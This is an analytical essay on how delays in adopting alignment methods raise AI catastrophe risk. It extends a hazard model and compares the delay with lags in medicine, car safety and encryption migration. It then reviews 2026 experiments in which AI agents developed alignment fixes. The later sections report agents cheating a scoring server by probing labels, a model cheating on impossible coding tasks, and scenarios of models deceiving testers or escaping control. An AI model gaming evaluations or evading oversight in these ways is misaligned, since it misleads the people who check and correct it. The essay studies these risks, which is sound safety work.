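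The model covers the period between fully automated software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The model sums the monthly hazards over the period, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H).

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that reduces both sources of danger. Let Q(t) be the stock at month t, and let B(t) be what the hazard would be without any of it. (Gan writes the stock as S, which here stands for the solution date.) Then

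hazard at month t = B(t) × e^(−Q(t)).

Each extra 0.69 units of knowledge halves the hazard. The reduction applies immediately, to the current model and to every later one.

The numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In that example, the probability of catastrophe during the period is 75% at full speed, but would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan models the second case as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues. He calculates that, to explain the fall, the research must produce 0.086 units of knowledge a month, so each month of research removes about 8% of all later hazard.

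#### Adding a lag

If knowledge takes L months to reach the models that need it, protection at month t depends on what researchers had learned by month t − L, and the hazard becomes B(t) × e^(−Q(t−L)). Gan doesn't include this lag. The lagged results below come from recalculating his scenario with it.

With a lag of six months, the last six months of research are not yet protecting anyone. They amount to 6 × 0.086 = 0.52 units of knowledge, so the hazard is e^0.52 = 1.7 times as high as it would be without the lag. A 75% probability of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39. Multiplying that by 1.7 gives 2.3, so the lag raises the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 1 − e^(−2.3), or about 90%.

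The hazard rises by a factor of less than 1.7 in the first six months, when there is little new knowledge to delay. Those months contribute only about 3% of the total hazard, so the result is still 90%. The table includes this adjustment and also shows a lower starting risk of 25%, which Gan uses as an alternative.

| Lag | Hazard after the lag has passed | Catastrophe, starting from 75% | Catastrophe, starting from 25% |
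|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 times | 75% | 25% |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 83% | 31% |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 90% | 38% |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 98% | 54% |

A lag does so much damage in this scenario partly because the danger comes late. AI speeds up AI research, so capability rises slowly for a year and then accelerates. Nearly nine tenths of the hazard falls in the last six months. With a six-month lag, nothing researchers learn in those months helps until the period is over, even though that is when they have the most capable models to study. If studying those models made their research more productive, the lag would do even more damage. In one of Gan's variants, productivity triples over the period, and a six-month lag would make the final hazard 2.6 times as high instead of 1.7 times.

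#### How far to trust the numbers

These percentages are not forecasts. Gan calls his scenario's magnitudes "judgments, not estimates". The 18 months, the 75% and the 40% are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan himself assumes that the capped case can be modelled as a 12-month pause. The productivity figure depends on all of these inputs. If research were half as productive, a six-month lag would multiply the hazard by 1.3 instead of 1.7. Gan also cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% to 10%. With the 1.7 multiplier, a six-month lag raises a 10% risk to 16%.

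The 75% may already include a lag. Forecasters who judge the total danger may well be imagining real companies, which take time to apply what they learn. If so, adding six months would count the same delay twice. It would make more sense to remove a six-month lag, which would lower the probability from 75% to a little over 56%.

Some safety knowledge probably needs little time to take effect. Half of the normal learning in the scenario requires no dedicated computing power, such as Gan's example of what a company learns from studying its deployed models. If that half protected people immediately and the rest took six months, the probability of catastrophe would be 83% instead of 90%.

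#### What a lag does to a pause

A pause is less effective if developers apply its results late. In the original scenario, a 12-month pause cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. With a six-month lag, the same pause cuts it from 90% to 57%, because only half of what researchers learn during the pause is in use when development resumes, and the developer stays six months behind afterward. The pause would have to last 18 months to bring the probability down to about 40%.

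One country could not safely pause for 18 months by itself, because its closest rival would catch up first, but two countries might manage it together. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a joint pause in which each side watches the other for secret development. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier, and the other side has less time to respond. In the paper's example, cooperation remains worthwhile for both countries until month 18.9, so an 18-month pause would only just fit. If both sides also committed to safety research that the other could verify, cooperation could last until month 25.5.

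A lag is also a reason to pause early. In the original model with constant productivity, the best time to pause is at the start. A later pause can be better if research becomes more productive and old knowledge loses its value. But a 12-month pause that begins in month 13.5, for example, leaves four and a half months of development afterwards. With a six-month lag, research done in the last month and a half of the pause would arrive too late to protect any of that development.

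#### Promising both safety and speed

Gan mainly asks whether a regulator can keep the monthly hazard below a fixed ceiling, as some proposals for legal risk caps would require, without delaying any capability by more than 12 months. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling. Lowering it to the ceiling takes 4.05 units of knowledge, and a developer that put all its computing power into safety could produce at most 0.236 units a month, so it would need at least 17.2 of the 30 months available.

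With a lag of L months, research from the last L months doesn't count, so the minimum rises from 17.2 months to 17.2 + L, or 23.2 months for a six-month lag. If the lag is longer than 12.8 months, no rule can keep both promises at the assumed productivity. A regulator would also need better evidence that safety research works. Without a lag, a rule can keep both promises only if research is at least 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes. A six-month lag raises that threshold to 0.72.

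The safest policy Gan studies in detail starts with a year in which the developer works only on safety and customers get no service. The developer then follows the original development path a year late. By then computing power has grown enough that this path takes only an eighth of it, leaving the rest for safety. This policy leaves a 2% probability of catastrophe at the assumed productivity. A six-month lag would raise that to about 6%, and would raise the lowest productivity at which the policy works from 0.69 to 0.86 times the assumed figure. The proportional increase in risk is large because an intense research effort has more unfinished work at any moment. Even so, 6% is far below the 90% risk at full speed, so the lag doesn't weaken the case for early safety research.

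### If alignment has no moment of solution

Großmann's view that nobody can solve alignment once and for all is also an objection to the idea of an adoption lag, because without a solution date there seems to be nothing to measure the lag from and no effective deadline.

In the lagged version of Gan's model, researchers learn a little each month rather than solving alignment on a single date, and each piece of knowledge starts protecting people L months later. Only research finished by month t − L can reduce the danger in month t, so every month has its own effective deadline. The lag raises the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 90% in a scenario where nobody ever solves alignment.

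In a continuous model, the solution date S depends on how much risk is acceptable. McAleese's threshold for a solution was a risk of about 1 in 1,000, but somebody else might accept 1 in 100. At 0.086 units a month, reducing a given hazard tenfold takes about 27 months of research, so the two people could disagree about S by more than two years even if they agreed that each improvement takes six months to reach the models in use.

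The delay can also differ from one piece of knowledge to another. If knowledge grows steadily, only the average delay affects the hazard. The hazard ends up 1.7 times as high whether all knowledge takes six months to take effect, or half takes effect at once and half takes a year.

Differences between developers don't average out in this way. Gan's scenario has three frontier companies. Suppose each accounts for a third of the hazard, and their lags are zero, six and 12 months. The average lag is still six months, but the probability of catastrophe is about 92% instead of 90%, because the slowest company adds more danger than the fastest one removes. If two companies immediately applied everything learned during the period and the third applied none of it, the probability would be about 94%.

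Other assumptions weaken the answer. Gan's formula treats all safety knowledge as real, but some promising methods will turn out not to work, and validation is partly meant to find out which. His main scenario also assumes that knowledge keeps its full value as models improve. In a variant where knowledge loses half its value between the first model and the last, a lag makes safety work less effective as well as late. A method discovered six months before the end and deployed only on the final model would lose nearly 40% of its value before anyone used it.

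The formula's most doubtful assumption is that partial knowledge gives partial protection, since every unit of knowledge lowers the hazard by the same proportion. That seems reasonable for failures that developers can notice and correct one at a time. It is less plausible for a system that could permanently escape control, where safeguards with one important gap might be little better than none. The hazard would then stay high until the last missing piece was in place. The day someone discovered that piece would be a solution date after all, even if nobody recognised it at the time, and the lag would run from there.

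## Engineering judgement and lags measured in other fields

The lags in these calculations are assumptions, because nobody has yet observed a solution to alignment being deployed across frontier systems. Better estimates have to come from engineers' judgement about how long careful projects take, or from delays measured in other fields.

### How much longer a careful project takes

The best-known judgement comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017) compares two imaginary projects with the same ideas about AI capabilities and similar computing power. One builds an aligned advanced AI, and its staff hurry where they can but stay careful enough to keep their chance of success above 25%. The other cuts every possible corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence. Yudkowsky claimed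 that the careful project ordinarily takes at least 50% longer than the reckless one, or two years longer, whichever is less.

If the reckless project needs T years, the claimed minimum delay is T/2 years or two years, whichever is shorter. A one-year reckless project implies a delay of at least six months, and one of four years or more implies at least two years. Scher and colleagues estimated that the United States had a six-month lead over China, which covers the minimum delay only if the reckless project would take a year or less.

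This delay differs from the adoption lag L because it covers all the extra work at one developer, including any done before the solution date, and leaves out the other developers and the law. It most resembles the part of L spent on validation and engineering at the first developer. The 25% threshold is also low, and a project that required a 99% chance of success would presumably take longer.

Yudkowsky supported the claim with comparisons from fields where mistakes are expensive or impossible to correct. Engineers can't fix some space probes after launch, so they check far more beforehand. NASA has written almost bug-free code for some projects, with several reviews and formal approval of every element, at what he estimated was 100 times the usual cost per line. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, kept their code smaller than that of big Linux projects, and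 he guessed that approving each element added much more than 50% to the time spent on each function.

He drew these comparisons from general knowledge and didn't measure calendar time. The NASA figure measures cost, and spending 100 times as much per line doesn't make a project take 100 times as long, because many people can check different parts at once. The comparisons make a 50% delay plausible but don't confirm it.

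The causes Yudkowsky proposed are easier to judge. An aligned system needs parts that a reckless project can leave out, such as monitoring tools, and some safety properties have to hold everywhere in the code. Tests take longer, changes need more approvals, and developers have to reject some quick solutions because they can't inspect them. If people must approve every major action the system takes, their speed limits the whole project. When something strange happens, a careful team stops to find the cause instead of trying patches until the system runs again. He thought these causes could add 50% to development time even if the alignment method was easy in theory.

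In July 2017, his colleague Nate Soares listed possible causes of these delays in *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*. It describes an imaginary company whose system could be improving itself recursively within a year if the company ignored the consequences, and gives 17 groups of discoveries that could force the company to stop and redesign, recode or retrain large parts of the system.

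In one example, the company wants alarms that go off when the system has certain kinds of thoughts. But those thoughts arise from interactions among many scattered parts, so there is nowhere to attach an alarm, and the company has to redesign the system before it can monitor anything. In another, the company stops the system from thinking about ways to deceive people, and the system loses the ability to ask its programmers clarifying questions. In a third, the company wants the system to consult people at key moments, but the system isn't capable enough to generalise from their answers, and making it capable enough would take it past the level the company considers safe. This would also delay validation, because the company couldn't test the safeguard on a model it considers safe.

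Soares later warned against reading the list as a forecast. He called it narrow and said it held the first things that came to mind on a particular day. He worried that readers would take these problems for a large share of what could go wrong. He expected the real difficulty to come earlier, when the team's tools show that the system wants to kill everyone and nobody understands the system well enough to change that. He estimated "many months" for several of the repairs, but the list gives no way to work out how many such repairs a project would need, so it can't be used to estimate L.

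The entries about the difficulty of pointing a system at a human concept are also partly out of date. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso told the publication Transformer that they now understand human values "fairly innately". But a model can understand a goal without pursuing it, so the difficulty of getting it to pursue the goal remains.

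### The argument from repeated attempts

AI development differs from a rocket launch in ways that weaken Yudkowsky's comparisons. Developers release new models often and can retrain a faulty one. They can also replace the model behind an online service without changing anything on users' computers.

Garriga-Alonso is optimistic about alignment because he thinks "we can fail at it many times and still be OK", a line that Transformer quotes. He doesn't expect any single new model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models need so much capital, improve relatively slowly during training and have so far continued a very smooth trend. In *Alignment will happen by default*, he adds that developers can probably use each aligned model to help supervise and align the next.

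If he is right, validation could be quick even when most attempts fail. In the earlier calculation, six-month tests, four-month repairs and a one-in-four chance of passing gave an average of 36 months. If each test and each repair takes one month, the average falls to seven months. Some of the extra work would also stop counting as a delay, because a developer that was going to retrain its model anyway can add the alignment method to the next training round, which a reckless competitor would also need.

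The argument holds only if people can notice, survive and learn from failures. A model that behaves well only under test gives them no failure to learn from. A misaligned model that helps train its successor could pass on its goals, and the next attempt would begin with a hidden fault. Soares similarly warns in his essay that if a team keeps removing the symptoms its detectors pick up, the detectors will eventually stop going off, whether or not the system is safe.

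Garriga-Alonso's evidence comes from models that people can still supervise. He wrote that every release seems to reduce cheating on tasks, but a commenter replied that, according to Anthropic's own report, Claude Opus 4.5 still cheated on impossible coding tasks 35% of the time, even when instructed not to. Developers can also run out of time for repeated attempts. In Gan's 18-month scenario, a developer that needed three months per round would get six attempts.

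Yudkowsky's claim requires only that reliability takes calendar time which developers can't absorb into work they would do anyway. It doesn't depend on the first failure being fatal. His comparison with space probes makes a stronger assumption, that there is a step nobody can rehearse, such as the first time a system is able to escape human control. If there is such a step, earlier corrections are practice under different conditions, and some of the extra checking has to happen before it. If there isn't, ordinary software updates are the better comparison. Both sides could be right about different failures. Developers can already find and reduce cheating on coding tasks by trial and error, but that is weak evidence that the same approach would work on deception by a model its overseers can't understand.

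### From medical research to practice

Medical researchers have studied the delay between discovery and use for decades, and many say that research takes 17 years to reach clinical practice. The usual source is a 2000 paper by Balas and Boren. *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?* (Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti, 2025) counted 2,237 citations of that paper by April 2025. Of the 135 articles it checked that had cited Balas and Boren since the start of 2024, 77 did so specifically for the 17-year gap.

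The number has weaker support than its popularity suggests. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on delays in health research and found that few were comparable. Three research teams had arrived at 17 years by measuring different things:

- Balas and Boren added together average durations from separate studies, to cover the whole path from original research to use.
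- A British team traced papers on the care of newborn babies back through four generations of citations. The time between the first generation and the last ranged from 13 to 21 years, and three of the five advances took 17.
- A book on the drug industry gave 17 years as the upper limit, and 12 as the average, for the time from discovering a drug to selling it.

*How long does biomedical research take?* (2015) likewise describes these as different but overlapping parts of the process. Morris and colleagues suggested that the agreement may partly reflect poor records. Citation indexes and people's memories reach back only so far, which limits how long a lag anyone can measure. Morris and colleagues also found that one of the studies Balas and Boren included in their total gave a range of 6 to 13 years, and that allowing for this range changes the total from 17 years to between 17 and 23.

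Balas and Boren also did their own analysis, which most people who cite them ignore, of how quickly doctors in nine clinical areas took up the findings of a landmark study. Thomson and colleagues report that use grew by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year, which gives 15.6 years to reach 50%. The evidence took 6.3 of those years to reach reviews and textbooks and another 9.3 to be put into practice. If use kept growing at that pace, it would take 31 years to reach every patient. The adoption lag in AI also runs until the last adopter, so 31 years is the closer equivalent.

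These estimates of the lag vary greatly depending on the start and end points used. All but the last come from the review by Morris and colleagues.

| Start | End | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical testing begins | US approval of a drug | about 7.5 |
| Publication of a trial (heart attack treatment) | Recommendation by experts | 6 to 13 |
| Publication of research | Citation in a UK guideline | 0 to 49, median 8 |
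| Research that made a drug possible | Drug on the market | 11 to 67, average 28 |
| Landmark study | 50% clinical use | 15.6 |

Few of these figures describe research that never reached patients. Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues (2026), in *Does It Really Take 17 Years for Clinical Trial Results to Reach Clinical Practice?*, plan to measure the lag again, using 159 reports of trials of anaemia drugs for people with kidney disease. They will count the time from the first public results to the first recommendation that uses them. But they chose trials that they knew had already contributed to a guideline, and they acknowledge that this isn't typical, so an average lag from this sample would be little help in estimating how likely a trial is to contribute to one.

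How quickly a field adopts a practice is not a reliable sign of good judgement. *Surgical implementation gap* (2022), a study of surgery in England, found that surgeons and officials considered trial results and often had plausible reasons for not acting on a single trial. Morris and colleagues report that doctors gave heart attack patients preventive lidocaine for 25 years without evidence that it worked. Similarly, if frontier developers all adopted an alignment method that nobody had validated, the lag would appear to be over.

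Emergencies can shorten the lag greatly. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* (2020) examined how a lag of 17 years might shrink to 17 months. Britain authorised a vaccine in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. The short final stage depended on early preparation, since much of the underlying research was already years old. Thomson and colleagues add that the same rush led people to use unproven treatments such as ivermectin.

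Most of the 15.6-year delay wouldn't apply to AI. It arises largely because thousands of doctors and hospitals have to learn about a finding and change what they do. Only a few companies develop frontier AI, their researchers follow each other's work closely, and one company's decision can change a model that millions of people use.

Testing is more relevant here than official review, and it took roughly four times as long. Of the 7.5 years between the start of clinical testing and US approval, about six passed before the company applied. AI developers also have to validate their methods, but they can test thousands of copies of a model at once, whereas drug trials have to wait for patients' bodies to respond. That advantage disappears for any failure that shows up only after long use in the real world.

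### New safety features in cars

The spread of car safety features is easier to measure, because registration records show which vehicles are on the road. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) combines US registration data with data on each model's equipment to estimate when 95% of registered vehicles will have each feature.

| Feature | Introduced | Due on nearly all new cars | On 95% of registered vehicles |
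|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic stability control | 1995 | 2011, by law | 2034 |
| Rear cameras | 2002 | 2018, by law | 2040 |
| Front automatic emergency braking | 2006 | 2022, by voluntary commitment | 2045 |

(The forecast for stability control includes vehicles on which it was only an option, so it may be too early.)

All three features were due to be in nearly all new cars 16 years after they were introduced. They then need another 22 or 23 years to reach 95% of vehicles, because people keep their old cars. The average US passenger vehicle is 12.8 years old, according to the National Safety Council. A law that applies only to new cars can't shorten that second stage by much.

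The 16-year figure applies to features that regulators or the industry eventually made almost universal. Carmakers introduced headlights that turn with the road in 2004, but by 2023 only about 7% of vehicles had them. The Highway Loss Data Institute doubts that they will reach 95% as soon as the others, if they ever do. One possible reason is that ordinary headlights can perform well enough in safety ratings.

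IIHS's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer*, from the institute's sister organisation, predicted that 24% of vehicles would have front automatic braking in 2023 and 10% would have adaptive headlights. Later estimates for that year were 28% and 7%. Automatic braking, which had an industry commitment behind it, spread faster than predicted, while adaptive headlights, which had none, spread more slowly. Two features are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits the idea that a binding or shared commitment speeds adoption.

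A company that runs its own models faces nothing close to the 22 or 23 years of fleet replacement, because it can switch every customer to a new version within days. But a developer can't recall copies of a model that people have downloaded, much as a carmaker can't add stability control to cars it sold years ago. Business customers who insist on keeping an old version are a milder problem, because the company can still withdraw it.

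The first 16 years are more worrying. Stability control worked from the start, yet for years carmakers sold most new cars without it. Nine years after it was introduced, it was standard on 23% of new model lines and optional on another 14%. Competition and cost could delay an alignment method in the same way, though AI products change much faster. If a carmaker redesigns a car every five years, 16 years is about three generations, and three generations of AI models at six months each would take 18 months. That conversion is only illustrative, since nobody knows whether adoption depends on product generations or on the time people need to negotiate, write rules and settle disputes.

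Driver-assistance systems also help before every car has them, because each equipped car makes some crashes less likely from its first day on the road. A study cited by the National Safety Council projects that these systems could prevent about 249,400 US deaths between 2021 and 2050, with scenarios ranging from 152,100 to 298,300. Much of that benefit comes while many cars still lack the systems. Partial adoption of alignment may help far less if one unaligned AI system can endanger everyone.

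### Replacing the world's encryption

Cryptographers face a problem with almost the same structure as the adoption lag. Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time but a large quantum computer could. Replacement methods exist, but *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (Mosca, 2015) warned that organisations had to switch before such a computer was built, and that the switch would be "neither easy nor fast".

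His test for whether they have enough time, now known as Mosca's inequality, uses three quantities. Let x be the number of years for which information must stay secret, y the number of years needed to move to new encryption, and z the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old kind. There is a problem if

x + y > z.

The secrecy lifetime x matters because spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. Suppose medical records must stay secret for 10 years, migration takes seven, and the quantum computer arrives in 15. The first two add up to 17 years, which is more than 15. Records that a hospital sends after year five still need protection in year 15, but the hospital keeps using the old encryption until year seven, so two years' worth of records are exposed. To avoid this, it would have had to start migrating two years ago.

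Without x, this is the same calculation as the one for the effective deadline. Migration time y corresponds to the adoption lag L, and z to the time left before the capability date C. Adding x makes the deadline earlier.

The move to quantum-resistant encryption since 2015 shows how long y can be even when the solution is public. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first quantum-resistant encryption standards in August 2024. On October 27, 2026, NIST (2026) published a report on timelines and migration steps for federal agencies. Coker (2026) reports in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* that it explains how to prioritize the most sensitive systems to meet a 2031 deadline. The government is therefore allowing about seven years between the standards and the end of its own transition, not counting the earlier work of developing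 and testing the methods.

In 2015, Mosca put the chance that somebody could break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, at one in seven by 2026 and one in two by 2031. Nobody had publicly done so by December 2026. But if a suitable quantum computer arrived in 2031, just as federal agencies finished replacing their encryption, the migration time (y) would equal the time until the computer arrived (z), leaving no time for messages to stay secret (x). Anyone who had recorded the agencies' older messages could read them, including those that had to stay secret for decades.

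The threat can also change faster than organisations can migrate, because research can bring z forward suddenly and migration takes years. In early December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) revealed that AI developers had privately disclosed discoveries affecting the encryption now in use. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that American, British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies then called for faster adoption of quantum-resistant encryption. Officials saw no immediate threat, but *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve.

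Purchases made today can also lengthen y. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications and that some equipment on sale now may be impossible to secure later, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*. AI developers could make a similar mistake by building products and data centres around a type of model that a later alignment method doesn't fit.

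The new standards also need checking after adoption begins, because later research can expose weaknesses in them. On December 3, NIST (2026) issued a statement on the implications of recent research for cryptographic security. As Otto describes, the events have shifted attention from faith in any one algorithm to agility, the ability to replace an algorithm quickly. Organisations can do this implementation work before they know which method they will need. An AI developer's equivalent would be the ability to retrain, retest and redeploy its models quickly with a different alignment method.

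Encryption is a closer comparison for AI alignment than medicine or cars. The protection is largely software, specialists prepare it before the danger arrives, and anyone who adopts it late remains exposed. The main difference is the number of adopters. Old encryption is in a vast number of devices with different owners, and both ends of a connection have to support a new method before either can use it. Frontier developers control their own models and don't need their software to be compatible with each other's, so their adoption stage could be much shorter.

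However, engineering and validation might take longer for alignment than for encryption. An encryption standard specifies a fixed algorithm, and a programmer can check an implementation by comparing its output with known correct answers. An alignment method has to work inside each developer's own training process, and testers have no list of correct answers for how a system more capable than they are should behave. Seven years is therefore a poor forecast for AI, as the lag could be shorter or longer.

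Even the secrecy lifetime x may have a counterpart. Suppose a developer releases a model that anyone can download. It isn't dangerous on release, but better tools or further training by others could make it so later. Here y is the time until developers stop releasing unaligned models, x is how long people keep using the last of them, and z is the time until such models can become dangerous. If x + y exceeds z, unaligned copies will still be in use when the danger begins, even if every developer has adopted the solution by then. Downloaded copies never expire, so x could be very long. A developer can control x only if nobody outside the company can copy the model.

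## Moving an alignment method into a production model

Two experiments that Anthropic published in 2026 offer more direct evidence of how hard it is to get an alignment method working in a production model than delays in replacing encryption or old cars do. In both, AI agents searched for new training methods, and researchers then checked how well the results held up on other models.

### A method that failed on Claude Sonnet 4

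The April experiment was about weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with a weaker one as its only teacher. The weak teacher stands in for people who will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used two small, openly available Qwen models, a teacher with half a billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts) and a student with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

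The measure was the share of the performance gap recovered:

share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

Here the best score is what the student achieves when it trains on correct labels instead of the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the answers right and a student trained on correct labels gets 80%. If a student trained on the teacher's labels gets 65%, it has recovered 5 of the 20 percentage points, or 0.25 of the gap. A fraction of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a fraction of 1 means it does as well as a student trained on correct labels.

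Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best score was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had its own workspace and a vague suggestion about where to start, such as reweighting the training data. The agents designed and ran their own experiments, shared findings on a forum and sent predictions to a server that returned a score. They reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

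The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test data. Some also cheated, for example by changing one answer at a time and watching the score to find the correct label. Anthropic disqualified the cases it detected.

Results on tasks the agents hadn't been optimizing for are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths problems and 0.47 on coding problems. Another leading method recovered 0.75 on maths but made the student worse at coding.

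The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training infrastructure. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it had scored 0.78 on the small models. The method that scored 0.97 therefore remains untested at that scale.

The 0.78 method uses information already in the strong model before it trains on the teacher's labels. It prompts the strong model to choose between two answers, using several wordings and both orders, and records how strongly the model favours each answer. It uses these results to identify labels that are probably wrong, corrects them, and trains the strong model on the corrected labels. It then repeats the process with the partly trained model.

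On Sonnet 4, the best configuration improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues traced the failure to the first step, where the model's initial leanings on production data were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they elicited the model's knowledge poorly, because they had it choose A or B in a single step without reasoning first. They also warn that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

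The coding results may have been an early sign of this problem. The method that failed on coding also depended heavily on the strong model's initial answers, which were much worse on coding than on maths. Testing the 0.78 method on more kinds of data might have revealed the same weakness before anyone tried it on Sonnet 4, though this is an inference.

A developer that tests only on small models could also discard a method that would have worked in production. Methods based on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) mostly failed in the April experiment because the models weren't capable enough. Wen and colleagues think these methods might work on stronger models.

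In this case, finding a method took days, and the first attempt to build it into a production model failed. One brief attempt can't show how long a determined effort would take, especially since the researchers had obvious next steps to try.

### Fixes for ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a broader problem in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on one of ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The target models had two to seven billion parameters. Each team had up to 48 hours, and each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

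The researchers scored each method on a benchmark by how much it closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. They combined the results from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which multiplies the results before taking a root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero overall, although its ordinary average would be 60%. This forced the agents to look for methods that worked on every benchmark.

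The researchers did not allow the agents to copy answers from a stronger model, and a separate monitor checked the agents' code before training. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the target model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not seen. Most of the gains carried over to Petri, a tool that uses AI models to audit other models in conversation. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had used.

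For comparison with the agents, 28 people with experience in AI safety research had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. However, the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best.

The fixes may have made the models less useful. Instruction-following scores fell under all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The rule against damaging capabilities didn't exclude these methods because the tests were too small to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. If the losses are real, they are part of the alignment tax, which is the money, time or performance a developer gives up by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. A developer would have to reduce these losses or accept them before release.

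Chen and colleagues found a clearer trade-off when they ran the search directly on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Twelve agents, each with eight chips, spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of unsafe behaviour at once. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best acceptable method scored 21.6 out of 100. Another method scored 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

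These larger searches also needed far more computing power. Twelve agents with eight chips each use about 16,000 chip-hours in a week. Five agents with one chip each would use at most 240 chip-hours in 48 hours, not counting the chips that score the results.

### An early version of Claude Opus 4.8

The test closest to production used Claude Sonnet 5 to align a slightly more capable model, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 saved partway through training. The checkpoint had already been trained on some alignment-relevant data but had not gone through most of Anthropic's production alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create new training data but couldn't change the training method.

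Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That solution used about 2,400 training examples built from simple templates and public datasets, while the developers of Llama 2-Chat, an older open model, used more than 1.4 million human judgements.

The released model, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), went through the company's full alignment training. The experiment shows that an agent could get close to the result of that training on one measure, but the 2,400 examples did not replace the full process in a released product.

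The most important limit is that Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Developers use this training to improve models at work such as coding, but it can weaken behaviour learned earlier. The 72% comes from a finished model and the 65% from a checkpoint immediately after the fix, so the real difference could be larger than seven percentage points. If later training undid the fix, the developer would have to repeat it or find a way to apply it at the end.

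The 65% was also measured with the same kind of Petri audit that Sonnet 5 was optimizing for. In the small-model experiments, the agents optimized for public benchmarks, and the researchers used Petri as a separate check. On Opus 4.8, some of the gain could come from fitting the audit and might not carry over to real use.

Researchers also already knew how to measure the ten failures. Some failures may be too new or rare to have a benchmark, and others may appear only when an agent works for days. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on these, because each attempt would need a long run to show whether it had worked.

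### Why the results differed

The experiments asked different things of their methods.

| | Sonnet 4 test | Larger open models | Early Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where agents developed the method | One pair of small models, mainly on one task | Small models, on three to five benchmarks per failure | The Opus 4.8 checkpoint itself |
| Where researchers then applied it | A production model with new data | Models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | Nowhere else |
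| Methods tried on the final target | 1 | 1 per failure | More than 50 |
| Result | No significant gain | Improvements carried over | 65% of the gap closed, against 72% for the released model |

One likely reason the April method failed on Sonnet 4 is that the search for it was narrow. To test the effect of narrowness directly, the August researchers had one team optimize for a single benchmark on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model is reading. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 2.0% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. A larger test with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, gave similar results.

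That evidence is about transfer between benchmarks. Nobody repeated the Sonnet 4 trial with a method developed on more varied data, so the claim that more variety would have helped is an inference.

How much the models differed probably mattered too. Going from a small open model to one 4.7 times larger is a much easier test than moving to a commercial model with different data and a different training system. The August experiment didn't test the second kind of transfer, because Sonnet 5 developed its fix on the Opus 4.8 checkpoint and the method didn't have to work on any other model.

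The kind of problem may also explain part of the difference. In April, the method had to recover correct answers from unreliable labels, and it failed when the strong model didn't provide a clear enough signal. Many of the August failures involve behaviour a model can already produce, such as refusing a harmful request. Making a model do this more consistently may be easier than extracting knowledge that its teacher lacks. This is also an inference, since no experiment varied the problem alone.

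Sonnet 5 had more than 50 attempts at its target, while the April researchers tried only one method on Sonnet 4. With 50 attempts, they might have found a better way to draw out the model's preferences.

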